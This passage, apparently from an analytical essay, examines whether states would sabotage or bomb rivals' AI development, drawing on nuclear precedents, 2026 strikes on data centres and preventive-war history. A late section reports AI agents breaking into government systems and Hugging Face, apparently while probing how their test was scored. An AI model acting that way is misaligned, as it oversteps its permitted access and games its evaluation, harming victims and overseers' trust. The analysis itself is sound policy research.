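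The length of the delay would depend on how much of the developer's compute the attacker destroyed. Suppose the developer's total compute doubles every seven months, the rate Epoch AI finds for the largest single site. Destroying half of it would put the developer back where it was seven months earlier. A two-year setback would require destroying about 91%. If the compute was spread over ten equal sites, the attacker would have to hit at least nine of them, on the territory of a nuclear power.

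The real delay could be shorter, because a company that lost its main training site could move the work to chips that had been serving customers. Iran had no civilian centrifuges to use instead after its plants were bombed. The delay could also be longer if chips or electrical equipment were hard to replace. China would have more trouble than the United States, since Washington would be very unlikely to license replacements for chips it had just destroyed. Iraq faced a similar obstacle when France refused to rebuild Osirak. Large transformers can take years to arrive in either China or the United States.

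Know-how is even harder to destroy. Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists in June 2025, and American intelligence still thought Iran could build a bomb within a year. In AI, the knowledge is spread among thousands of people at competing companies, and some of these people take it with them when they change employers.

The most worrying part of the nuclear record is probably how targets responded. Iraq hid its programme after Osirak, and Iran shut out the inspectors in 2025. Most AI development is commercial, and much of it is still fairly open, but if China damaged an American data centre, Washington might bring the leading companies under military control, move their computers underground and stop them from publishing anything about new models. China could react in the same way to an American attack. On Braut-Hegghammer's reasoning, the United States and China are the kind of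 target most likely to rebuild, because both have the expertise and powerful people committed to the technology.

### Secret sabotage

Covert damage might provoke less of a reaction, at least until the victim recognised it. AI training often breaks down without any sabotage. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model in 2024, or about one every three hours, mostly because of faulty hardware. An outsider could hide a small disruption among so many accidents, but developers who are used to failures also know how to recover from them. Despite the interruptions, Meta's computers spent over 90% of the time on useful training.

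A saboteur would probably do more harm by making a model unreliable in ways its developer was slow to notice. The developer might then have to repeat months of work, and would have trouble trusting the result. Nobody outside the companies and intelligence services knows how feasible such sabotage is against a well-defended project. The possibility is worth taking seriously because Stuxnet's effects went unexplained for months, but Stuxnet also suggests that even a clever operation may not cause a long delay.

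The same uncertainty could lead a government to blame a rival for an accident. If an important training run failed during a crisis over Taiwan, American officials would suspect China before engineers had finished looking for a fault. Given the habits of mind that Jervis described, officials who expect sabotage will find it hard to accept an innocent explanation, such as a broken cooling pump.

### Hackers already inside American infrastructure

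In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency, the FBI and several allied agencies warned that Chinese state hackers known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. Because spying could not explain the group's choice of targets, the agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt or destroy infrastructure in a major crisis or war. China denied any involvement.

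One victim was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the hackers stayed for more than 300 days. A town of about 10,000 people is unlikely to hold state secrets, which supports the agencies' reading. Their warning was about a general conflict with the United States, most plausibly over Taiwan, and did not accuse China of planning to attack AI. But AI data centres use electricity from the same grid, so access gained for such a conflict could also be used against them.

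Power cuts alone would do little to delay AI development. When Natanz lost power in 2021, centrifuges spinning at high speed broke. Computer chips that lose power mostly just stop, and large data centres have backup supplies. Russian hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, but engineers restored it within hours. To delay an AI developer for months, an attacker would have to wreck equipment that takes months to replace, which is much harder to do and to pass off as an accident.

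The United States has reportedly made similar preparations, placing potentially damaging code inside Russia's electricity grid, according to a 2019 *New York Times* report. Governments may regard such access as a deterrent, but relying on it is dangerous because defenders can remove it once they find it. In January 2024 the FBI announced that it had deleted malware from hundreds of American routers that Volt Typhoon had been using to hide its activity. A government that expects to lose its access soon has a reason to use it early in a crisis. A victim that discovers the hackers may also be unable to tell whether they came to spy or to attack.

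## Attacks on data centres in 2026

In 2026 armed forces bombed data centres in the Gulf, Iran, Ukraine and Russia. *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026) reports that attackers had previously targeted data centres mainly by hacking. The strikes provide the first direct evidence of how bombing affects computing facilities, since the nuclear cases offered only indirect evidence. They are weaker evidence about why a government would attack a rival's AI, because they all happened during wars that had started for other reasons.

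### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone struck near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. The Uptime Institute, a data-centre research firm, considers this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

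Amazon said the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 Amazon services were disrupted. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* reports that banking, payments, taxi apps and food delivery were disrupted.

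Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into *availability zones*, which are separate clusters of one or more data centres. Customers who spread their work over several zones should notice little if one fails. This protects well against accidents. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least two fail in the same month is about 0.03%. But an enemy can choose to hit two, and the March attack knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Bahrain lost one zone in March and another in April, and the whole region went offline.

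Amazon had been urging customers to leave since the first Bahrain zone failed, and most left before April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. On 15 September the company admitted that it could not recover the data that remained. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reports that everything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three Emirati zones was permanently lost.

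Amazon gave no date for normal service in either country. It promised an update on the Emirates "in the coming months" and on Bahrain in early 2027, so the repairs will take far longer than six months. Some of the delay may be deliberate, since a company has little reason to install expensive servers where another drone could hit them.

### Iran's changing reasons

In March Iranian state media said that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon supported the US military, according to torre.news' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps also published a list of 29 technology targets in the region, including sites belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir. Clancy and Naugle add that Iran later threatened the Stargate AI project in the Emirates. Iran is not known to have struck it.

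When the IRGC next claimed to have destroyed Amazon's site in Bahrain, it gave a different reason, calling the attack a reply to the killing of Iranian leaders. According to The Insider's *КСИР объявил об атаке на облачный дата-центр Amazon в Бахрейне*, the IRGC had warned the day before that more killings would bring attacks on American IT and AI companies, which it accused of spying on targets and coordinating air raids.

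On 21 July the IRGC said it had fired cruise missiles at Amazon in Bahrain, this time because the United States had bombed the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant (Sputnik, *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes*, 2026). It again claimed to have destroyed its target, but nobody could independently verify this (Altawell, *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). Three days later it again announced that it had destroyed an Amazon building there, which it described as an intelligence data centre that helped the US army (Kommersant, *КСИР заявил об уничтожении дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне*).

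The IRGC's damage reports are hard to trust after three announcements of this kind, although satellite images did show extensive damage. The IRGC responded to each new grievance by attacking Amazon in the same small country, which suggests that the company was a convenient American target. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told Goldman that to Iran, Amazon "might as well have an American flag painted all over it".

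The claim about military support had some basis. Amazon shares a Pentagon cloud contract worth $9 billion with three other companies, and the US military used Amazon's cloud to run an unclassified version of Claude. But no public evidence shows that any of this work took place in the buildings Iran hit.

### Sharif University

Iranian media reported a US-Israeli strike on a data centre at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran on the evening of 5 April. Anews' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) relays a claim by the Iranian news agency Fars that the site supported Iran's national AI platform and thousands of other digital services. Iranian officials said in late 2024 that they had brought all domestic AI projects into this platform, according to Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran*. If that is even partly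 true, Iran had put an unusually large share of its AI work in one place.

How much equipment Iran lost there is unclear. Its first vice-president, Mohammad Reza Aref, said that Iranian knowledge was "not contained in concrete". He would have said so whatever the losses, but Iran's nuclear scientists had already given him some grounds for the claim.

The strike looks less like an attack on AI when considered alongside the other damage. An official at Iran's science ministry counted 44 damaged scientific and higher-education centres, according to Iranian state television (Press TV, *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers*, 2026). Sharif also had ties to Iran's military, and the European Union first sanctioned it over them in 2012, so it could easily have been a target even without its AI platform. Goldman describes an American attack on an Iranian data centre as a response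 to Iran's attacks on its neighbours' data centres, which would make the motive retaliation.

### Russian strikes on Ukraine

Russia stepped up its attacks on Ukrainian data centres and telecommunications in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought the Kremlin was looking for another way to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield. In its view, the attacks were meant to weaken Ukraine's economy (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure*, 2026).

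On 23 September a Russian attack destroyed a Kyiv data centre belonging to the web host MiroHost. Only about one in twenty of its customers were affected, because MiroHost had reserved enough backup computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Interfax-Ukraine's summary of a *Scientific American* article. Two days later an attack on Kyiv's Solomianskyi district killed at least three people and injured seven. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) reports that 100,000 households lost internet access.

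The strikes damaged or destroyed data centres of at least eight Ukrainian companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. Two popular file-sharing sites were among those hit. None of the companies is known for developing advanced AI, so Russia is very unlikely to have been trying to hold back a rival in that field.

### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex and Sberbank

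Ukraine retaliated in October with a drone strike that started a fire at a Yandex data centre in Sasovo, south-east of Moscow. Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, shut the site down. The website of Russian Railways had problems, and a bus company near Moscow could not sell tickets online, according to NDTV's *Drone Strike Hits Major Data Centre Owned By Leading Russian AI Company*.

A day later Ukrainian drones partly disabled another Yandex data centre in the Kaluga region. IBC World News' *Ukraine Strikes Yandex Data Centre in Russia* reports that Yandex arranged for other cloud providers to take its customers. Ukraine also hit a Yandex site in Vladimir. By the middle of the month two of the three sites were still out of action, and the security researcher Oleg Shakirov said nobody really knew how bad the damage was, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am.

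Ukraine then attacked a data centre in the Saratov region that belongs to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank and the developer of the AI model GigaChat. A senior Sberbank manager said the attack had not affected operations. This is plausible if the site was still under construction, as Mint reports. However, UA.News' *The NYT reported on a new front in the economic war* mentions a large internet outage after the attack.

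The Yandex strikes came closest to hitting AI development. Yandex said in 2021 that two of its three supercomputers built around Nvidia's A100 chips, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were in Sasovo. It used those two to train YandexGPT, one of Russia's leading AI models. The third, Galushkin, is in Vladimir. Ukraine struck the reported locations of all three within days. Tom's Hardware thinks the two Sasovo machines had little chance of surviving the fire there, but Yandex declined to say whether they were damaged.

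Even destroying them completely would have little effect on the global AI race. Chervonenkis ranked 19th among the world's supercomputers in 2021 and now ranks 101st. It performs 21.53 petaFLOPS at the high precision used in scientific computing. An H100 reaches up to about 0.067 petaFLOPS at that precision, so on paper about 320 H100s would match it. The New Carlisle data centre had the equivalent of more than 470,000 H100s.

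The loss would matter much more in Russia. Shakirov expects Yandex to struggle to replace its equipment because it has to import most of it, and sanctions and strong demand elsewhere make that difficult. Tom's Hardware suggests that Yandex might have to train future models on Chinese infrastructure. An attack on a few thousand old chips could therefore delay Russian AI for longer than it would delay a company that can order replacements.

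### Was AI development the target?

| Target | Attacker's apparent reason | What the site did |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain | Retaliation, and Amazon's work for the US military | Ran commercial cloud services |
| Sharif University, Tehran | Unclear, possibly retaliation | Ran Iran's AI platform and many other services |
| Ukrainian hosting companies | Probably economic pressure | Hosted websites and business systems |
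| Yandex | Retaliation and military disruption | Ran cloud and consumer services, and trained AI models |
| Sberbank, Saratov region | Probably the same as for Yandex | Possibly nothing yet |

An attacker's stated reasons should be treated with some caution, because some reasons are easier to defend under the law of war than others. Kubo Mačák, an expert in that law, told mitk.am's source that a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A data centre that stores military intelligence or runs military AI tools might qualify. An attack meant to hold back a rival's research for the next decade would be much harder to justify, so a government with that aim would have good reason to cite the data centre's military uses instead. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British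 think tank, thinks the strikes on data centres probably broke the law anyway.

The choice of targets is better evidence of the attackers' aims. A government that wanted to slow a rival's AI would find the sites with the most training chips and attack them until the chips were destroyed. Iran instead hit commercial cloud sites, and Russia hit web-hosting companies. The IRGC did accuse AI companies of helping with air raids, but those raids were already happening. That is closer to bombing an ammunition depot than to a preventive attack on a technology that might shift power later.

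The evidence that an attack was aimed at AI development is strongest for Yandex. Ukraine could have learned the locations of Yandex's three supercomputers from the company's announcements, and it later attacked the developer of Russia's other leading model. However, Yandex also provides Russia's maps, email and payments, which would make it a target for anyone trying to disrupt daily life. The Kaluga site isn't known to hold any of the supercomputers. A senior official familiar with the operation said that Ukraine wanted to show the Russians it could respond in kind.

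The intended target at Sasovo was uncertain at first because the data centre stands on the grounds of Sasta, a machine-tool maker that supplies Russia's defence industry and has been under British sanctions since 2024. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack* did not establish whether the drones were aimed at Yandex, Sasta or both. The strikes on Kaluga and Vladimir soon made it look unlikely that the data centre was hit by accident, but they didn't show that Ukraine was targeting the AI chips.

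None of these cases is a convincing example of a state attacking AI development because it feared a rival's future power. Ukraine may have seen the damage to Yandex's supercomputers as a bonus, and whoever bombed Sharif may have thought the same about Iran's AI platform, but it would be odd to call either attack an act of AI rivalry. According to Sberbank, Russian developers are six to nine months behind the Americans and Chinese, and Ukraine faced far more urgent threats from Russia than the development of YandexGPT.

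### How easy are data centres to disable?

A few drones put large commercial data centres out of action for months, which leaves little doubt that such attacks can work. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, whose analysis Mint summarises, points out that damage to the power distribution or cooling can stop a data centre even if the servers survive. Data centres also cannot move, and the industry's security standards deal mainly with intruders on the ground.

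Owners can do a little to protect data centres from drones. They can put screens around generators and cooling units, hang nets to obstruct aerial reconnaissance, and use radar and cameras to spot approaching drones. Stopping the drones is harder, because aviation law generally forbids companies to jam or shoot them down without official permission, and some newer drones don't emit radio control signals.

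Keeping copies of data elsewhere has worked better than any of these measures. MiroHost lost a building but kept about 95% of its customers online, whereas Amazon's customers with data only in Bahrain lost it for good. The location of the copies also mattered. MiroHost's spare capacity was in countries that Russia was not bombing, while Bahrain's zones were all within Iran's reach. Russian companies have fewer options, because Russian law requires them to keep much of their data in Russia. In October, some were talking to the government about using data centres in friendly countries.

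Backups would preserve an AI developer's existing models but would not replace the computers needed to train new ones. According to Mint's summary, small sites close to users can take over some computing tasks but not the work of the large clusters that train advanced models.

Nobody has yet bombed a data centre as large as the eighteen-building site in New Carlisle, Indiana. The handful of drones that shut down Amazon's sites in the Gulf might do much less damage at that site, and an attacker would first have to get them there. But a dozen drones might do more harm if they were aimed at the electrical equipment rather than the roofs. The 2026 attacks are not enough to tell how much damage a small drone attack would do to a site this large.

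Iran may affect AI most by deterring investors. The Emirates is revising its plans for a major AI data-centre project and is considering dispersed sites, underground halls and blast-resistant buildings, according to Reuters reporting in The Times of Israel. These changes would probably raise the project's cost. Some insurers have become reluctant to cover such projects. Iran may therefore delay AI in the Gulf without having destroyed any important training chips, although the Gulf states are wealthy and still want to build.

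### Would nuclear powers do the same in peacetime?

Iran and Ukraine were already at war when they attacked, so bombing a data centre added little to what they stood to lose. Suppose a war will do a government 4 units of harm whether or not it bombs its enemy's data centres, and retaliation for the bombing would add 0.1. The bombing is worthwhile if the government gains more than 0.1 from it. In peacetime, if the same bombing had an even chance of starting the war, the expected harm would be about 2, so a government that would readily bomb a data centre during a war might not do so before one.

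Iran attacked American-owned data centres in the Gulf and Ukraine attacked Russian ones, although the United States and Russia have nuclear weapons and their attackers do not. Nuclear weapons evidently do not protect commercial data centres once a war is under way. But Iran did not attack the United States itself, and Ukraine had been bombing Russian refineries and other infrastructure long before it attacked Yandex. Neither case is much like China bombing a data centre in Indiana, or the United States bombing one in Inner Mongolia, during a trade dispute.

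The attackers also used drones and missiles and, in most cases, soon made clear that they were responsible. A nuclear power that wanted to slow a rival's AI in peacetime would probably try to stay hidden, so the strikes of 2026 don't show how well secret sabotage would work.

The strikes are a better guide to how states would act during a war than before one. Russia and Ukraine went from occasional damage to deliberate attacks on each other's data centres within a few weeks, and each could cite the other's actions as justification. If China and the United States fought over Taiwan, their commanders could cite these precedents and argue that data centres were lawful targets because both armed forces use commercial AI. American-owned data centres in Asia would be the obvious first targets for China, because attacking them would carry less risk of nuclear retaliation than attacking the American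 mainland.

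## Where AI rivalry differs from past rivalries between states

Some older rivalries are a better guide to how great powers behave in peacetime than the wartime bombing of data centres in 2026. In each of the three described here, the stronger state saw a rival building weapons that could end its advantage. Some of its officials talked of destroying those weapons first, but the state never did so.

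### The Anglo-German naval race

From 1898 Germany built a battle fleet against Britain, which had the world's strongest navy. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, planned for two large German warships to every three British ones. He wanted the fleet to have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, so that Britain would have to accept Germany as an equal.

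Many Germans feared that Britain wouldn't let Germany finish building its fleet. In 1807 the British had attacked Copenhagen and taken neutral Denmark's fleet to keep it from the French, and Germans worried that they would do the same at Kiel. The fear had some basis, because in late 1904 Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, suggested to King Edward VII that British ships go to Kiel and seize the German fleet. The King replied, "My God Fisher, you must be mad," according to a journalist who heard the story from Fisher.

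The Admiralty's records contain no plan for such a raid, and Fisher probably just wanted Berlin to hear about it. Berlin took such talk seriously. Kaiser Wilhelm II had his army and navy staffs plan to seize Denmark if war came, to keep the British out of the Baltic. In February 1905 a junior naval minister, Arthur Lee, said in a speech that the navy would strike before the enemy had time to read about the declaration of war. The British press hardly noticed, but Wilhelm summoned the British ambassador and said that he, Wilhelm, would probably face demands for a larger fleet.

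Britain had its own scare in 1909. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* describes reports that Germany had secretly ordered dreadnoughts, the newest type of battleship, ahead of its published timetable. In November 1908, shipbuilders were supposedly gathering materials for ships they were not due to start until the following April. Germany had promised some contracts early, but the extra ships Britain feared never appeared, and by then Britain had ordered eight more of its own.

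Britain raised taxes to pay for its navy and stayed ahead. It entered the First World War with 45 dreadnoughts and similar ships built or under construction, against Germany's 26. Germany would have needed 30 to meet Tirpitz's ratio. Britain did not need to attack a fleet it could outbuild, and not all its leaders thought war was coming. The International Churchill Society (2015) recounts that Winston Churchill, who became minister for the navy in 1911, saw the German fleet as an "ever-present danger" but did not believe "in the theory of inevitable wars".

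War still broke out in 1914, and in this case the state that had fallen behind in the naval race turned out to be the more dangerous one. According to 1914-1918-online, the race did not cause the decision to fight, but losing it added to German leaders' panic about decline, and so to the risks they took that July.

### Preventive war against the Soviet Union, 1945–54

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one. The CIA had thought the most likely date for this was mid-1953. American leaders feared that a nuclear-armed Soviet Union would be bolder in Europe, where it had a much larger army, and that it would eventually be able to destroy American cities.

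Preventive war had prominent American supporters. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project that built the atomic bomb, wrote soon after the war that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy an untrustworthy country's capacity to make atomic weapons. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war "to compel cooperation for peace", and the government disowned his speech. The air force then suspended General Orvil Anderson, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. President Truman called preventive war "the weapon of dictators".

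In 1953 President Eisenhower privately wondered whether the United States owed it to future generations to start a war with the Soviet Union at the best moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff raised the possibility of starting one before the Soviet Union could build up a large stock of hydrogen bombs. By early 1955 Eisenhower had approved a policy that ruled out preventive war.

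The United States held back from a preventive attack on the Soviet Union for both moral and practical reasons. A military study in 1949 found that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself bring surrender, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. The United States was safest from nuclear retaliation in the years when it had the fewest bombs and the poorest information about targets. Later it had more bombs, but so did the Soviet Union. By then Washington also had an acceptable alternative, which was to arm itself and its allies and wait.

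RAND thinks a state with a monopoly on AGI would be more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent one. The United States, the only country to have had a nuclear monopoly, did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. This shows that a monopolist can have strong reasons not to attack, though it doesn't refute RAND's comparison.

### China's bomb, 1963–64

In the early 1960s, American officials expected China to test a nuclear bomb within a few years. Many thought China's leaders were more reckless than the Soviet Union's, and feared that even a few bombs would help China intimidate its neighbours.

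In July 1963 President Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. That September Kennedy asked Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, whether aircraft carrying commandos could reach the nuclear site at Baotou in northern China.

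A 1964 State Department study concluded that Chinese nuclear bombs would change the military balance too little to justify the risks of an attack. That September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested its first bomb a month later.

An attack might have missed the plant that produced the bomb's fuel. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and suspected that the plutonium would come from Baotou, but the bomb used enriched uranium from Lanzhou.

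### How AI compares

In some past rivalries, the worried government found that it could tolerate what its rival was building. Britain outbuilt the German fleet, and the United States relied on deterrence against the Soviet Union and decided that a few Chinese bombs would not change much. Other governments have judged differently, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, though Iraq was far weaker than a great power. Whether a government attacks a rival's AI development depends largely on whether it could tolerate coming second.

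| Feature of AI | In the earlier rivalries | Which way it pushes |
|---|---|---|
| AI may speed up AI research | Warships and bomb factories took years to build | Towards attack |
| Nobody can count capability reliably | Observers could count ships, though not perfectly | Both ways |
| Rivals can copy or steal models | Spies could steal a bomb design but not the factories | Away for the state behind, towards for the leader |
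| Private firms build it | Governments ordered the weapons | Slightly away, but makes promises of restraint less believable |
| Rivals need each other's supplies | Britain and Germany traded heavily, the Cold War rivals very little | Away from bombing, towards trade restrictions |
| Civilian and military uses mix | Battleships and bombs had no civilian use | Both ways |
| Both leading rivals have nuclear weapons | Only the United States had them before 1949, and China had none before 1964 | Strongly away from open attack |
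| A rival could lose control of its AI | No close equivalent | Towards sabotage, but also towards cooperation |

### A race with a finish line

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a race needs a clear finish, which is why people don't speak of a race for GDP. For AI, the supposed finish is a decisive strategic advantage. If AGI doesn't provide one, they argue, the loser has much less to fear, because other countries could catch up and the winner could not dominate them all combined. The naval race had no such finish, since Britain could always order more ships.

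If racing means trying to be first, a state can race by speeding itself up or by slowing its competitors down. A government that has decided to race therefore already has a reason to interfere with its rivals, even if at first it only withholds chips.

The finish of an AI race would matter more if AI sped up its own development. Rendall and colleagues describe how AI could improve software, design better chips and help make more of them, and each improvement could contribute to the next. They cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that, within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks, technology would be advancing more than ten times as fast.

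Suppose one developer begins advancing ten times as fast as before, six months before its rival does the same. By the time the rival speeds up, the leader will have made five years of progress at the old rate. Britain did not face this problem in its naval race with Germany, because a dreadnought took two or three years to build and Britain could order a ship in response before the German one entered service.

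If such an acceleration is possible, it's the strongest reason to expect the AI rivalry to end differently from earlier ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even the winner of the race could dominate the losers completely. But a government that believed the winner would do so might fear that it would get no second chance if it lost. The British government in 1909 and the US government in 1964 had little reason to fear that.

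### What rivals can count or copy

In 1909 Britain overestimated Germany's battleship programme, even though battleships are among the easiest weapons to count. Within a few years, a count of the ships showed that the extra ones did not exist. A similar count would not correct a mistake about a rival's AI.

Hidden cyberattacks make the balance of power even harder to judge. Rendall and his co-authors suggest that a state could enter a confrontation wrongly confident of winning because it didn't know that hackers had already compromised its systems. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, is more hopeful. He argues that commanders who can't rule out a hidden intrusion should have less confidence in any complex operation, which could make war slightly less likely. Hidden intrusions are dangerous mainly when leaders haven't considered them, so Fearon's argument looks stronger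 for armed forces that have spent years defending against hackers.

A state that is behind can steal from its rival instead of attacking it. In the same collection, Karl Mueller suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans reach AGI first, stealing what it could, and trying to put the technology to better use. Attacking would then make little sense, because it would damage the research China hoped to copy. The leading state, however, may want to act against its rival before it loses its lead.

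Copying also limits what an attack can achieve in the long run. Rendall and his colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If so, destroying the largest data centres would delay a rival but could not permanently stop it from getting the technology.

### Companies and trade

Private shipyards built many of the dreadnoughts, but governments ordered the ships and decided how to use them. AI companies build models for their own reasons, and Mueller notes that Chinese leaders might doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI built by an American company. That doubt makes American AI look less like a government weapon, but it also makes an American promise of restraint less credible, since Beijing can't be sure that the companies would obey.

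Before 1914, shipbuilders that profited from naval rivalry, along with their supporters in politics and the press, made it hard for either government to cut back. Rendall and his co-authors see a similar pattern in the American technology industry's lobbying about China.

Britain and Germany went to war even though they were important customers for each other, and British planners had prepared to use that dependence against Germany through a blockade and economic warfare. Mutual dependence in AI probably makes bombing less attractive, because neither side wants to lose its supplies. But it also lets each side hurt the other without bombing, as the United States and China have both found.

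### Civilian uses and nuclear weapons

Britain could easily tell a German battleship from a civilian ship, but military AI is harder to distinguish from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easier to recognise, for example by requiring distinct hardware or digital watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts or avoid exclusion from important markets.

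This could help people tell a military drone from a commercial one. It would do less to calm fears about a frontier model, because the model a rival fears may be the same one that millions of customers use. A largely civilian data centre is at least an awkward target for an open attack, even if outsiders can't tell what else it is used for.

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason to expect restraint. Fearon compares a conflict between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

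In a contest over who will accept more risk, the side that cares more can prevail over a stronger one, and that side may be the attacker rather than the data centre's owner. A government convinced that a rival's superintelligence would end its independence might accept more risk to prevent it than the rival would accept to retaliate for the loss of some electrical transformers. Fearon's comparison therefore gives good reason to think that nuclear powers won't invade each other over AI, but less reason to think that their data centres are safe from limited attacks.

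### Fear of a rival's mistake

A rival's failure with AI could be a disaster for everyone, whereas Britain would have welcomed the German fleet sinking at its moorings. Rendall and his colleagues fear that a superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend might harm people as a by-product of pursuing those goals, for example by using up resources that people need. They think humans could stop such a system only before it became superintelligent. In the 2023 survey, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

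A government that took this danger seriously could have a reason to sabotage a careless rival even if it trusted the rival's intentions and did not want to overtake it. It would also have to act early, when the evidence was weakest.

The benefit of sabotaging an AI project depends on how many others are taking the same risk. Suppose two projects each have an independent 5% chance of ending in disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is just under 10%, and stopping one project cuts it to 5%. With ten projects, the chance is about 40%, and stopping one cuts it only to 37%. A 2020 study that Rendall and his co-authors cite found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries. Few of those were near the frontier, but sabotage will make less sense as more developers catch up. Sabotage could also make the damaged project more dangerous if its owner skipped safety tests to recover lost time.

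A frightened government can also offer help. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Americans feared that its successor states would lose control of their nuclear weapons, and Congress paid to help secure and dismantle them. But those governments needed the money, and the weapons would not soon make them stronger than the United States. An AI developer close to a breakthrough would be much less willing to give a rival access to its work. Rendall and his colleagues hope that states might still cooperate on safety research, since each would benefit if the other knew how to keep its systems under control.

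### When a company's agents break in

In 2026 companies' AI agents entered government systems, including the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If an American company's agents did the same to China's national health insurance system, Chinese investigators would find a skilled intrusion from American data centres into a system with records on more than a billion people. If the company also had a Pentagon contract, they would suspect a deliberate operation before they considered an accident.

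An AI company might not know at first that its own agents had carried out an attack. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The Cuban missile crisis lasted 13 days, so a week's delay could take up about half of a crisis of that length.

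The true explanation for AI agents' actions may also sound like a poor excuse. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how their test was scored. An official in Beijing would need a lot of trust to accept that as the reason for a break-in at a ministry.

Suppose the official starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. He expects the company to apologise and give a technical explanation after 90% of accidents, but also after 60% of deliberate operations, as a cover story. After the apology, he should still put the chance of a deliberate operation at 40%. Independent inspectors could do much more to reassure him. If they correctly identify 90% of accidents and mistake only 5% of deliberate operations for accidents, a finding of accident would by itself lower his estimate from 50% to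 about 5%.

Britain and Russia used an inquiry to settle a dispute of this kind. In October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan mistook British fishing boats in the North Sea for Japanese torpedo boats and fired on them, killing two fishermen. Britain, which was Japan's ally, came close to war with Russia. An international commission of admirals investigated, and Russia paid compensation.

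An inquiry into an AI agent would be harder to arrange, because much of the evidence would be on the AI company's servers, alongside its most valuable secrets. Washington would be reluctant to give Chinese inspectors access to them, and Beijing would be unlikely to regard an American organisation such as METR as independent.

Real accidents also make it easier for governments to pass off deliberate attacks as accidental. A state could use a commercial AI agent to sabotage a rival, then let the company apologise for what looked like an accident. Mueller considers better tools for tracing cyberattacks clearly worth having, and they would threaten nobody. But tracing an intrusion to a company's computers would not show whether a government had ordered it.

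## Threatened sabotage and demonstrated restraint as ways to keep the peace

Better tools for tracing cyberattacks help only after an attack, but researchers have also proposed ways to keep a frightened government from attacking. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would threaten to sabotage any bid for superintelligence, to deter anyone from making one. Under a strategy of restraint, the leading state would keep developing AI while convincing its rivals that it would not use its lead to destroy them.

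### How MAIM is supposed to work

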